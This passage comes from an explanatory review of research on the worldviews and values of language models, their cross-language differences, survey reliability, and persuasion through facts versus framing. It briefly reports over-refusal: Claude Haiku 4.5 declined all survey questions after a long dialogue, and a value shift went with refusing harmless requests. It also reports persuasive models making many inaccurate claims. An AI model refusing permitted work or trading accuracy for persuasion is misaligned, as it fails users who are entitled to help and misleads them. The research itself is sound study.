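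The eight models are not independent, because they learned from overlapping text, some may have learned from the output of others, and their developers use similar post-training methods. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight unrelated people would be, and it may reflect little more than how companies currently build models. But a user who switches from one chatbot to another would still get the shared answers.

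### Post-training, roles and long dialogues

The bleaker picture may come partly from post-training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on the Good, Safe and Alive scales and just below it on Enticing. After post-training, the model described the world as less good, safe and alive, but its Enticing score did not change significantly.

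One explanation they offer is that a model trained to anticipate harm in users' requests comes to describe the world as more dangerous. Kim and colleagues found that removing the refusal behaviour from smaller models moved their survey answers closer to people's, which is consistent with this explanation. But Meta's post-training combined several steps, and comparing a single pair of models can't show which steps mattered or whether other companies' models change in the same way.

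Some of the base model's likeness to people may also be noise. Its answers varied more from run to run than the assistant's, so the researchers ran it twenty times instead of ten. Picking among the six answers at random would give an average of 2.5 on every scale, which is within one standard deviation of the human average for Safe and Alive and just outside it for Good. The base model did better than chance on Enticing, so its answers were not all noise, but an average near the human one doesn't by itself show that a model has a human outlook.

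Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested how easily the answers change by telling the models in one sentence that they were an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The first two roles did not change the primal beliefs, and the tax roles shifted them slightly. Answers to the longer questionnaire changed more. The philosopher role moved the models towards the view that reality has a spiritual dimension, and both tax roles moved them towards putting human interests ahead of nature's. The tax evasion role changed the most answers, especially on moral and social questions, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to play it.

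A longer prompt, of 171 words, had a larger effect. It set out four contemplative principles, including mindfulness and boundless care, without giving the model a role. It moved more than half of the positions on the longer questionnaire and raised the scores for Safe and Alive.

After the 60-message dialogues between two copies of a model, scores on all four primal scales rose towards the human averages. The models also moved towards the views that truth and morality are relative, that all behaviour is determined and that nature is conscious. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered all 42 questions in a fresh session but declined them all after its dialogue.

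These dialogues were unlike most conversations with users. The prompt invited the models to explore any idea they chose, and copies of four of the seven models drifted into the meditative language that Anthropic had first reported in Claude. The researchers also gave the longer questionnaire after only one dialogue per model, so one odd dialogue could have strongly affected the results. Still, different models moved in similar directions. People who talk at length to different chatbots might therefore meet the same assumptions, but these would come from the kind of conversation as much as from the models.

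### Values across companies and countries

Larger surveys of models have covered values. In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 models questions from the World Values Survey, which researchers use to compare more than a hundred countries. One of the survey's questions, quoted in Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), is whether men have more right to a job than women when work is scarce.

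The answers place each country and model on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of minorities and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, centred on religion and family, to secular ones.

All but one of the models were in the self-expression half. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. The models were often more secular, too. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, and that a DeepSeek model was the most secular of all. The Economist asked its questions in English.

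The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on texts published before 1931. According to Il Post, its answers were more conservative and less secular than the other models', but less traditional than answers from Latin American or African countries. This suggests the training text matters a good deal, but Talkie is only one model and may differ from the rest in other ways.

A country's position on the map is the average of its people, so many Swedes are further along the self-expression axis than Sweden is. A model that scores higher than Sweden on this axis therefore differs from every country's average. It may still resemble some individuals, although no individual takes part in millions of conversations as a model does.

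The models also differed widely, as the investor Tunguz points out in his reading of the magazine's chart. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis, while DeepSeek R1, from Hangzhou, was in almost the same place as GPT-4o, from San Francisco. Tunguz attributes the resemblances to shared training data and similar human raters, and the differences to post-training. His explanation is a guess, but the positions count against a simple version of the view that models share the same defaults. The models had self-expression values in common but agreed much less about religion and tradition, and a company's new model could be further from its previous one than from a competitor's.

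#### American values in Chinese models

The Chinese government requires Chinese models to embody socialist values. If developers could easily give a model the outlook they want, Chinese and American models should differ clearly. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten models from each country. It used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and beating children can be justified, and 36 statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about matters such as harm, equality, loyalty and authority. Each model answered 20 times in each condition, and thousands of Chinese and American people had answered the same questions.

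Haslett and colleagues rescaled every respondent's ratings to have the same average and spread, so that a general tendency to give high ratings would not affect the comparison of priorities. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's. For ratings rescaled like this, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation coefficient, where 1 means the same pattern of priorities, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite pattern.

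All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity to Americans was higher by about 0.30, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Both figures exclude five models that refused at least one question, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts. When models were not assigned a nationality, their country of origin made no detectable difference to their answers on the moral foundations statements.

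Haslett and colleagues also asked the questions in Chinese and told models that they were Chinese. On the World Values Survey questions, a model's similarity to a national group rose slightly, by about 0.04, when the language matched that group, and by about as much when the assigned nationality matched.

The moral foundations results are harder to read as a sign of national values. The average Chinese answer was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people, which shows how much people within one country disagree. But every model's answers were closer to the Americans' by a much wider margin.

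A few topics produced most of the tilt. Like Americans, the models gave high ratings to statements about caring for others, which Chinese participants rated no higher than average. The models also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the reasons, since companies keep their training data secret. They mention that about half of the text on the web is in English, that Chinese companies may train models on the output of American ones, and that post-training for harmlessness rewards concern about harm.

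These are moral opinions, and a shared opinion about casual sex is weak evidence of what a model assumes a person to be. A model can agree with Americans on that question and still put the community before the individual, as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B did in the survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues. An earlier comparison of two American and two Chinese models, described by Haslett and colleagues, also found individualist values in the American pair and collectivist values in the Chinese pair. Chinese and American models may therefore share moral opinions but differ on an assumption that matters for advice about families, though four models in one study and eight in another are too few to be sure.

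### The language of the question

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft, Han and Liu compared how much the language of a question and the choice of model affect answers to survey questions. They took 260 items from the World Values Survey, which has official versions in English, simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan). They asked GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek Chat v3 each item 300 times in each language, but left out some sensitive items in simplified Chinese because the original survey had not asked them on the mainland.

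With 300 answers to each item, Han and Liu could compare whole distributions of answers instead of averages. They measured the distance between two distributions P and Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

M = ½(P + Q)

divergence = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

M is the mixture of the two distributions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

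The divergence between languages was close to 0 for most items but much larger for a minority. Answers in the two Chinese scripts were similar, while answers in English differed more from both. When Han and Liu mapped all twelve combinations of model and language, the points clustered more by language than by model, so two companies' models answering in English tended to be closer to each other than one model's English answers were to its Chinese answers.

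The divergence can be close to 0 even when a user would notice the difference. If a model agrees with a statement in 90 per cent of its English answers and 60 per cent of its Chinese ones, the divergence is only about 0.09. The overlap Han and Liu found on most items therefore doesn't rule out moderate shifts on many of them.

The language also affected how the models responded to persuasion. Han and Liu placed short texts before some of the questions, such as a claim that immigration raises national income and a description of public concern about immigration. Conservative texts moved answers most in English, and liberal texts moved them most in simplified Chinese. All four models showed broadly this pattern.

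This is compatible with the small effect of language that Haslett and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose that 80 per cent of Americans and 20 per cent of Chinese people accept a statement, and that every model accepts it 70 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent in Chinese. Language would then account for all the differences among the models' answers, as in Han and Liu's map. The models would still be closer to Americans in both languages, as Haslett and colleagues found. Han and Liu also found a clear gap between models and people in all three versions.

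A study in *Nature* suggests a political reason for some of the variation. According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă*, the same model gives different answers in different languages, and the answers tend to be closer to the government's positions where the press has little freedom. State media presumably make up more of the available training text in those places.

Language differences weaken the idea that chatbots spread one set of assumptions around the world. But people who use the same language could still get similar defaults from whichever chatbot they choose. Han and Liu's results support this narrower claim for opinions on social and political issues. Han and Liu did not test assumptions about what a person is, which might vary with language either more or less than opinions do.

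### How far questionnaires can be trusted

Researchers doubted such surveys before any of these results appeared. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined the Political Compass Test, a set of political statements that researchers had often given to models, usually forcing them to pick one of the offered answers. They found that models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose. The answers also changed with the method of forcing, and could change when a statement was reworded. They changed again when the researchers asked for open-ended replies.

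In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raised a similar doubt about whether models consistently resemble particular cultures. They tested whether a model's resemblance to a culture survives changes in question format, whether resemblance on some issues predicts resemblance on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They found inconsistency on all three counts. A researcher who tested only one format could therefore attribute a result to the model when the format produced it.

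Both works tested models that companies have since replaced. Repeated runs by Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that newer models are fairly consistent when the question format stays the same. On the 42 worldview questions, two runs of the same model gave different answers 13 per cent of the time on average, compared with 22 per cent for runs of two different models. The researchers shuffled the options every time, so a habit of picking the first one can't explain the consistency.

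Models varied widely around these averages, though. Claude Opus 5 contradicted itself on 5 per cent of questions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 21 per cent. Asking DeepSeek's model the same question again changed the answer about as often as switching to another company's model typically did.

When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 statements about primal world beliefs, the models' scores differed from the originals by an average of only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. This makes it unlikely that the models were reproducing answers to a test in their training data. But the rewording was mild, and one paraphrase did little more than change "events are happening" to "events happen". The researchers repeated the longer questionnaire but didn't reword it, so it is unclear whether the split over individual and community would persist if the questions were phrased differently.

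A model's survey answers, even if consistent, may not match the advice it gives. It could disagree in a survey that everything happens for a reason, but still offer a lesson when a man asks what losing his job was meant to teach him. A short survey could also miss what people read because, according to Il Post, chatbots tend to answer general questions cautiously and become more categorical when a user presses them.

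Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for a link between models' survey answers and how often they replied safely to dangerous requests, such as requests for help spreading a disease. Prompts that moved a model towards the view that moral standards are relative also tended to make its replies safer. The correlation was 0.66, but it was the strongest of 39 examined, so it may be partly due to chance. The same shift was also correlated with refusing harmless requests, so it may simply have accompanied a greater readiness to refuse.

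### Values in real conversations

Conversations with users avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to choose from a list. *Values in the Wild* (2025) reports Anthropic's analysis of the values Claude expressed in real use. The researchers found thousands of values and sorted them into five groups: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values accounted for more than half of the times Claude expressed a value.

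In practice, Claude mostly expressed values about doing a task well and getting things right, which gives a different impression from the World Values Survey results on God, abortion and the environment. Many of the values matched its training to be helpful, harmless and honest. "Accessibility", for example, fits helpfulness, and "historical accuracy" fits honesty.

Values about knowledge are close to worldview assumptions. A model that always stresses historical accuracy treats records and evidence as the way to settle what happened, which a family with its own stories about the past might not. But the analysis recorded only values, so readers have to infer the assumptions behind them.

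The values also depended strongly on the task. "Healthy boundaries", for instance, came up disproportionately often when people asked for relationship advice. People vary in this way too. A doctor talks about confidentiality with a patient and about sample sizes with a colleague without changing her mind about either. To show that models lack stable assumptions, researchers would have to find different answers to the same issue in different tasks.

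A survey of values can also suggest what a model assumes, as the example of healthy boundaries shows. Someone who speaks of boundaries pictures people as separate individuals, each with a limit that others should respect. If Claude regularly advised users in these terms, that would be a sign of the individualist default in the replies people actually receive. "Elderly welfare" was also among Claude's values, and it would fit either reply to the daughter. Researchers would have to read how the advice uses such words, since a model can recommend boundaries to protect a relationship or to escape it.

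*Values in the Wild* draws on real conversations, so it is good evidence about what Claude's users read. But users' questions already contain assumptions, which are hard to separate from Claude's defaults. The paper also covers only one company's models.

### What would settle the question

A stable assumption should recur when the wording, the language and the task change. The existing studies have varied these one or two at a time:

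| Study | Models | Wording | Language | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Sola and colleagues | 8 | Light paraphrases of the 18 statements | English | Two questionnaires, plus safety tests |
| The Economist | 25 | One survey | English | Questionnaire |
| Haslett and colleagues | 20 | Two surveys | English and Chinese | Questionnaires |
| Han and Liu | 4 | One survey, with and without persuasive texts | English and two forms of written Chinese | Questionnaire |
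| *Values in the Wild* | Claude | Users' own words | Not varied by design | Whatever users asked for |

A better test would take one assumption, such as that adults make major decisions alone, and vary everything else. Researchers could ask the question in ten ways and in very different languages, such as English, Turkish and Mandarin. They could also set tasks where the assumption might appear unprompted, such as advising the daughter, summarising an article about home care, or writing a story about a family that moves house. Speakers of each language would then rate how much say each text gives to relatives, without knowing which model wrote it.

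Researchers would also need to vary what the user says, with some requests from a daughter who wants to stop feeling guilty, some from one who can't imagine leaving her parents, and some from one who gives only the facts. If the replies change to match the daughter's own view, the model is mostly agreeing with her. If they favor the same choice in all three cases, that preference comes from the model.

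With enough replies, researchers could calculate how much of the variation in the ratings comes from the model, the language, the wording and the task. If the ratings stayed much the same across all four, that would be strong evidence for a shared default. Large differences between languages but not between models would extend Han and Liu's finding from opinions to an assumption. If small changes of wording mattered most, the evidence would favour the role-play view.

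Comparing a model's survey answers with its advice would be especially informative. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100 for how much say the family should have, a model averages 65 in its survey answers and 30 in its advice. Its survey answers would then be a poor guide to what it assumes when giving advice, which is what users read.

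## How researchers separate worldview from information

If the woman with the job offer decides to move after talking to a chatbot, the facts in its reply or the framing may have changed her mind. The information effect is the part of the change that comes from facts and arguments, and the framing effect is the part that comes from how the reply presents them.

### Facts, framing and their interaction

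A person's opinion after reading an AI system's reply may depend on both the facts in the reply and how it frames them. Each person reads only one reply, so researchers can't observe what the same person would have thought after reading one with different facts or framing. They therefore assign people to replies at random and compare the groups' average opinions.

Two sets of facts and two framings make four possible replies. Suppose f₁ includes the home-care service and f₀ leaves it out, while w₀ begins with the family's needs and w₁ begins with what the woman wants. Then:

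information effect = Y(f₁, w₀) − Y(f₀, w₀)

framing effect = Y(f₀, w₁) − Y(f₀, w₀)

interaction = [Y(f₁, w₁) − Y(f₀, w₁)] − [Y(f₁, w₀) − Y(f₀, w₀)]

The interaction is the amount by which the framing changes the effect of the facts. The effect of the facts, the effect of the framing and the interaction add up to the whole difference between Y(f₀, w₀) and Y(f₁, w₁).

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is readers' average rating, from 0 to 100, of how much they agree that the woman should take the job.

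| | Begins with the family (w₀) | Begins with the woman (w₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the care service (f₀) | 40 | 46 |
| Includes the care service (f₁) | 50 | 62 |

The information effect is 10 points and the framing effect is 6. When the reply begins with the woman, the care service adds 16 points instead of 10, so the interaction is also 6 points. A reader who already sees the decision as the woman's might take the service as a reason for her to go, while one who is thinking about the family might see it as a poor substitute for a daughter.

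A study that compared only the replies that scored 40 and 62 would find a difference of 22 points but could not divide it between facts and framing. Comparisons like this are common. For example, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compares search results with and without an AI summary, which supplies facts, a framing and a convenient shortcut together. Even with all four averages, a researcher could not assign the interaction to either the facts or the framing alone. Counting it as an effect of the facts would attribute 16 of the 22 points to them, while counting it as an effect of the framing would attribute 12 points to the framing.

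In real replies, the slant also affects which facts appear. Suppose that a model which puts the family first tends not to mention the care service, while a model which puts the woman first does mention it. If f(w) stands for the facts that a model with slant w would choose, the difference between their users is

Y(f(w₁), w₁) − Y(f(w₀), w₀)

which in the example is the full 22 points. The models' slants caused all of it, although 10 points came through a true and relevant fact.

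These numbers all describe an opinion about one woman's job. The same arithmetic would apply to an ontological assumption, but the results might differ. Learning about a care service could change many readers' advice about the job without changing anyone's idea of what a daughter is.

### Five tests

The most direct test keeps the facts the same and changes the framing. If two groups of readers then differ by more than chance can explain, the framing made the difference. Keeping the facts the same is harder than it seems. Of the two replies about the job offer, only the one that began with the family included the point that the daughter's share of the care would fall to her brother. This follows from facts in both replies, but a reader who hadn't thought of it has learned something, and a strict researcher would count it as an argument. Order can also inform people, because a reader who trusts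 an adviser may reasonably assume that whatever comes first matters most.

The opposite test keeps the framing the same and changes the facts. It shows whether information influences people and by how much, but it can't show that framing is unimportant, because the framing never varied. Extra facts also make a reply longer and make its author seem better informed. Readers may respond to that impression without taking in the facts.

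Researchers can also quiz readers on what they remember. If two groups remember the same facts equally well but hold different opinions, those facts probably don't explain the difference. However, a quiz covers only a few facts, and people often forget a fact but keep the opinion it gave them. Comparing only the readers who got full marks undoes the random assignment. If one text is harder to follow, the people who got full marks on it are unusually attentive, and their opinions may differ for that reason.

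Researchers come closest to detecting an assumption when they ask about matters the text never mentioned, because an assumption bears on many issues. If people who read the reply centred on the woman later agree more strongly that a patient should choose a treatment without consulting relatives, facts about train times and falls can't easily explain the change. But facts can also have wide effects, since someone who learns that one charity wasted its money may trust other charities less. And if readers' answers don't change, the researchers may have asked about something too remote.

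Results are harder to interpret when researchers warn some readers about the slant in advance. If the warning weakens the effect, readers may have corrected for a framing they would otherwise have missed, or they may have stopped trusting the whole text, including its true statements. If the warning makes no difference, the facts may have persuaded them, or they may have tried and failed to correct for the framing. The test is more useful when researchers also check whether the warned readers still believe the facts.

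### An experiment with history summaries

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary factual summary can change a reader's opinions. They studied latent bias, a slant from a model's training that no user asked for. Their 1,912 participants resembled the US population in several respects, such as age and education.

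Each participant read about two events. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In 1968, the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, held a series of protests calling for teaching on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The protests led universities to set up departments of Ethnic Studies.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions of the two texts. One version came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, wrote the other three. For the default version, they told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it a set of political opinions taken from survey answers, and it wrote about the events from that point of view. All the versions were factually accurate.

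After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether teaching should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged the scores over the two events.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
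| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The default summaries moved the average as much as if one reader in ten had shifted a single step towards the liberal end of the scale. The averages, 3.47 and 3.57, are on either side of the midpoint between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal". Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes a small movement sound like a change of category. Karell himself calls the effects modest in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026).

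#### What the default effect measures

Shu and colleagues interpret the difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia as the persuasive effect of GPT-4o's latent bias. That would follow if Wikipedia were neutral, but if its texts leaned slightly conservative, a balanced summary would also have made readers more liberal by comparison. Some of the same researchers say in a related article that they don't consider any source unbiased, and that they chose Wikipedia because people use it. The result is therefore good evidence that it matters which of the two sources people read, but it can't show how far either is from neutral.

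The liberal and conservative versions avoid this problem because researchers can compare them with each other. Their readers' opinions differed by 0.31 points, three times the difference between readers of the default version and readers of Wikipedia. This is much stronger evidence that accurate summaries of the same event can lead to different opinions.

Framing alone may not have been responsible. An accurate account of the strike could spend a paragraph on the workers' wages and a sentence on residents' fears of disorder, or the reverse, or leave one of them out. The researchers made sure that the versions were accurate and shared some central facts, but not that every fact was the same. They therefore measured the combined effect of a slant and the selection of facts that came with it. Chatbot users experience this combination, but measuring it doesn't separate the framing effect from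 the information effect.

The effect of the default summaries also looks less certain when readers are grouped by their politics. The default summaries had no statistically significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives. The liberal summaries made all three groups more liberal by about 0.2 points each, while the conservative summaries had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives.

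One possible reason is that each group is much smaller than the whole sample, so a difference of 0.1 could easily go undetected. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can compare the evidence for and against an effect, and it moderately favoured no effect of the default summaries in every group. The overall effect is an average of the effects in each group, so if the default summaries made no difference in any group, the overall result was a fluke. This could have happened if slightly more liberals received the default version by chance. A larger experiment could settle this, but until then the default effect is plausible but uncertain.

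The experiment covered only two events, both protests. In a supplementary analysis, GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even without the instruction to act as a historian. This makes it less likely that the two events were unusual, but it is evidence only about the model's output, not about readers. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, and their latent biases may differ.

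Every version measured readers' opinions on a social or political issue. A reader could come to approve of strikes without changing any assumption about what people are or what can be known. To test assumptions, researchers could have used the same summaries and asked readers, for example, whether individuals or groups do more to shape history.

#### What the readers remembered

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports how well people remembered such texts. Its larger experiment appears to be the same one, since the events, the four versions and the final sample of 1,912 all match. After each text, participants answered three multiple-choice questions, and all four versions contained the answers.

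Readers of the default summaries remembered more than readers of Wikipedia, with a Cohen's d of 0.48. In an earlier experiment with 193 people, the difference was the same size between readers of a GPT-4o summary of the strike and readers of a University of Washington blog post, but the researchers had told the model which facts to include. Karell and colleagues suggest that AI summaries are easier to remember because they are clearer. The summaries in the larger experiment tended to have shorter sentences than the Wikipedia texts and scored better on two standard measures of readability.

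This offers another explanation for the default effect. People who understand the strike better may sympathise more with the strikers, so clear writing could have produced an information effect without any slant. But readers of the conservative summaries remembered slightly more than readers of the default ones, and their opinions moved in the conservative direction. Clarity alone therefore doesn't make people more liberal, though it could still make any text more persuasive.

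Readers of both slanted versions did better than the Wikipedia group on quiz questions about facts that all the texts shared, yet their opinions moved in opposite directions. The shared facts can't explain that difference, so the cause must be the framing or facts that appeared in only some of the texts, which the quiz didn't cover.

Karell and colleagues also told half of the participants whether a person or an AI had written their texts. AI summaries improved recall whether or not readers knew who had written them. The labels disclosed the author but not the political leaning, and the article reports their effect on memory rather than on opinion, so this did not test the effect of warning people about a slant.

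### Summaries of a fixed text

Researchers can also control the facts by asking a model to summarize a source text. They then compare the values in the summary with those in the source. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind, run in 2021 on an early version of GPT-3. This version was close to a base model, since OpenAI had done little to turn it into an assistant. No users took part, so the findings concern only the model's output.

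The researchers, who had lived in ten countries between them, chose laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values they expected to differ from mainstream American ones. They had the model summarize each text several times and discussed as a team whether the summaries preserved those values.

| Source text | Summaries that kept its values | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, which puts public safety before gun ownership | 4 of 6 | A warning that the law will end the right to self-defence |
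| Simone de Beauvoir's ironic account of men who want a woman to resist and then give in | 3 of 9 | Advice that women find nice men boring and prefer dangerous ones |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on Germany's duties to refugees | 6 of 20 | A statement in favour of limiting immigration |
| French government text on secularism as a shared civic value | 1 of 12 | A claim that many people see Muslims as a threat |
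| United Nations convention on women's right to decide how many children to have | 7 of 8 | A remark that the UN's opinions about women are all bad |

Johnson and colleagues interpret many of these changes as a pull towards American values, with the firearms law as their clearest case. In the World Values Survey, 69.5 per cent of Americans chose freedom over security, compared with 51.2 per cent of Australians. More than 90 per cent of GPT-3's training text was in English, and a model trained on such text might well continue an excerpt from a gun law with an angry post by an American gun owner.

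The other cases are less clear. Advice about nice men and dangerous men is not especially American. GPT-3 also did badly with a speech by Malcolm X, who was American, and produced text so offensive that the researchers didn't publish it. The model may often have failed because it was bad at summarising. The researchers acknowledge that they chose striking examples to illustrate what can happen, so the counts don't measure how often it happens in general.

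The summaries changed more than the framing. The one that warned about self-defence also mentioned a coming confiscation of all firearms, which was not in the excerpt. A user who read it would have received both a different value and a false claim, and if their opinion changed, either could have been the cause.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that texts negotiated by many countries resist such changes because their wording reflects several value systems or is deliberately neutral. However, the difference between keeping the values in seven of eight summaries and in four of six could easily be due to chance.

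These results are weak evidence about current chatbots, which developers train extensively to follow instructions. The design is still useful because the source text provides a standard of comparison that Wikipedia could not provide for Shu and colleagues. Researchers could repeat it with a current model, have people who don't know the study's purpose rate the values in each text, and measure whether readers of the source and readers of the summary form different opinions.

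### Facts in persuasive conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that facts account for most of the persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

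In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with people who had no such conversation. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than any other instruction. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them.

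This is close to a direct comparison of information and framing, and information was more persuasive. However, the comparison was between instructions given to the models, which may have been better at listing facts than at reframing an issue. The result also concerns only framing used deliberately to persuade. A default assumption influences users differently, if at all, because neither the user nor the developer needs to be aware of it.

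Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested, which differed in model, instruction and training. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it accounted for 75 per cent.

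The researchers randomised the instructions and the models, but not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also write more and sound more expert. The 0.3-point figure is therefore a pattern across conditions, and adding one fact to a particular conversation might have a larger or smaller effect. The remaining 56 per cent of the variation has other causes, which could include framing.

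A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), supports the pattern. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while a constrained version made about 12 and was less persuasive. Across the conditions with human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. The relationship was about as strong among the human persuaders alone, so it isn't specific to AI. These figures are based on averages for whole conditions, though, which usually follow a pattern more closely than individual conversations do. The constrained AI may also have offered fewer arguments and examples, as well as fewer facts.

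#### Information that misleads

An information effect can occur even when the information is false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate.

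People seem to have responded to the amount of information without distinguishing well between true and false claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that additional false ones increased persuasion.

These results partly support the view that users simply learn from chatbots. Facts and apparent facts matter a great deal, while framing techniques matter less than many people feared. But the results fit less well with the idea that this influence is ordinary learning, because the models selected claims that supported one side and a large share of the most persuasive material was wrong.

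The difference of 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the history summaries corresponds to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, reading a 200-word message in which GPT-4o argued for a position moved people's opinions by 6.1 points, and conversations with the same model moved them by about 9. The two studies used different questions, countries and comparison groups, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that, in a single encounter, a model's default slant affects opinions less than a deliberate attempt to persuade.

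### Conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested the power of facts on a harder case, belief in conspiracy theories. In the study, 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence on the points they had raised. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, for example from 80 to 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. Many psychologists have thought that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet a psychological need or help a person belong to a group, which gives believers a motive to ignore whatever counts against them. Costello and colleagues proposed instead that earlier attempts to change these beliefs had failed because the evidence was too general.

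*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 participants to find out which part of the conversation mattered. The effect survived most of the changes, which suggests that it didn't depend on any one of the features the researchers altered. They attribute the effect to the facts, as the title indicates. People might also give way because they regard a computer as objective. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this possibility with 955 participants, and its full title reports that the dialogues work even when people think the AI is human.

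The psychologist Robbie Sutton is not convinced that this refutes the older theories. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, he argues that the needs behind the beliefs remain, and notes that most participants still believed their theory afterwards, though less firmly. Both sides could be right, since evidence may weaken a particular belief without affecting the outlook that made it attractive.

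Costello and colleagues report that participants also became less inclined to believe in conspiracies that the dialogue had not discussed. This spread to other topics could mean that people had changed a general assumption, such as that powerful groups secretly control events. But they might also have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the facts, since someone who learns that the evidence for one conspiracy was poor has some reason to doubt the evidence for others. A change that spreads to new topics is therefore not enough to show that framing caused it.

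It is also unclear how far the findings apply to worldviews. A conspiracy theory makes claims about what happened, so documents or measurements can count against it. A worldview can include assumptions that no document can prove, such as that a daughter is first of all an individual. Pennycook says in an MIT Sloan article that evidence matters more than people thought, as long as it is related to what they believe. If facts have little bearing on an assumption, framing might affect it more than it affects political opinions or conspiracy theories, or neither facts nor framing might have much effect. The experiments on political opinions and conspiracy theories can't show which is true.

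### Changed views without changed values

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) comes closer to measuring something deeper than an opinion. Participants talked to an AI that was restricted to the world of 1930 and used texts from the past as its sources. They were more likely than the comparison group to agree that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present (Cohen's d = 0.59) and that it had shown them a perspective they hadn't considered (d = 0.44). The change seems to have come mainly from a different view of the past rather than a better opinion of the present.

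Much of this was an information effect, because the AI gave people a new source on what earlier generations thought. The source was selective, since historical texts record what people were willing to write in public, not how they behaved. Participants generally said they had become more aware that their values belonged to a particular time, rather than saying that their values had changed.

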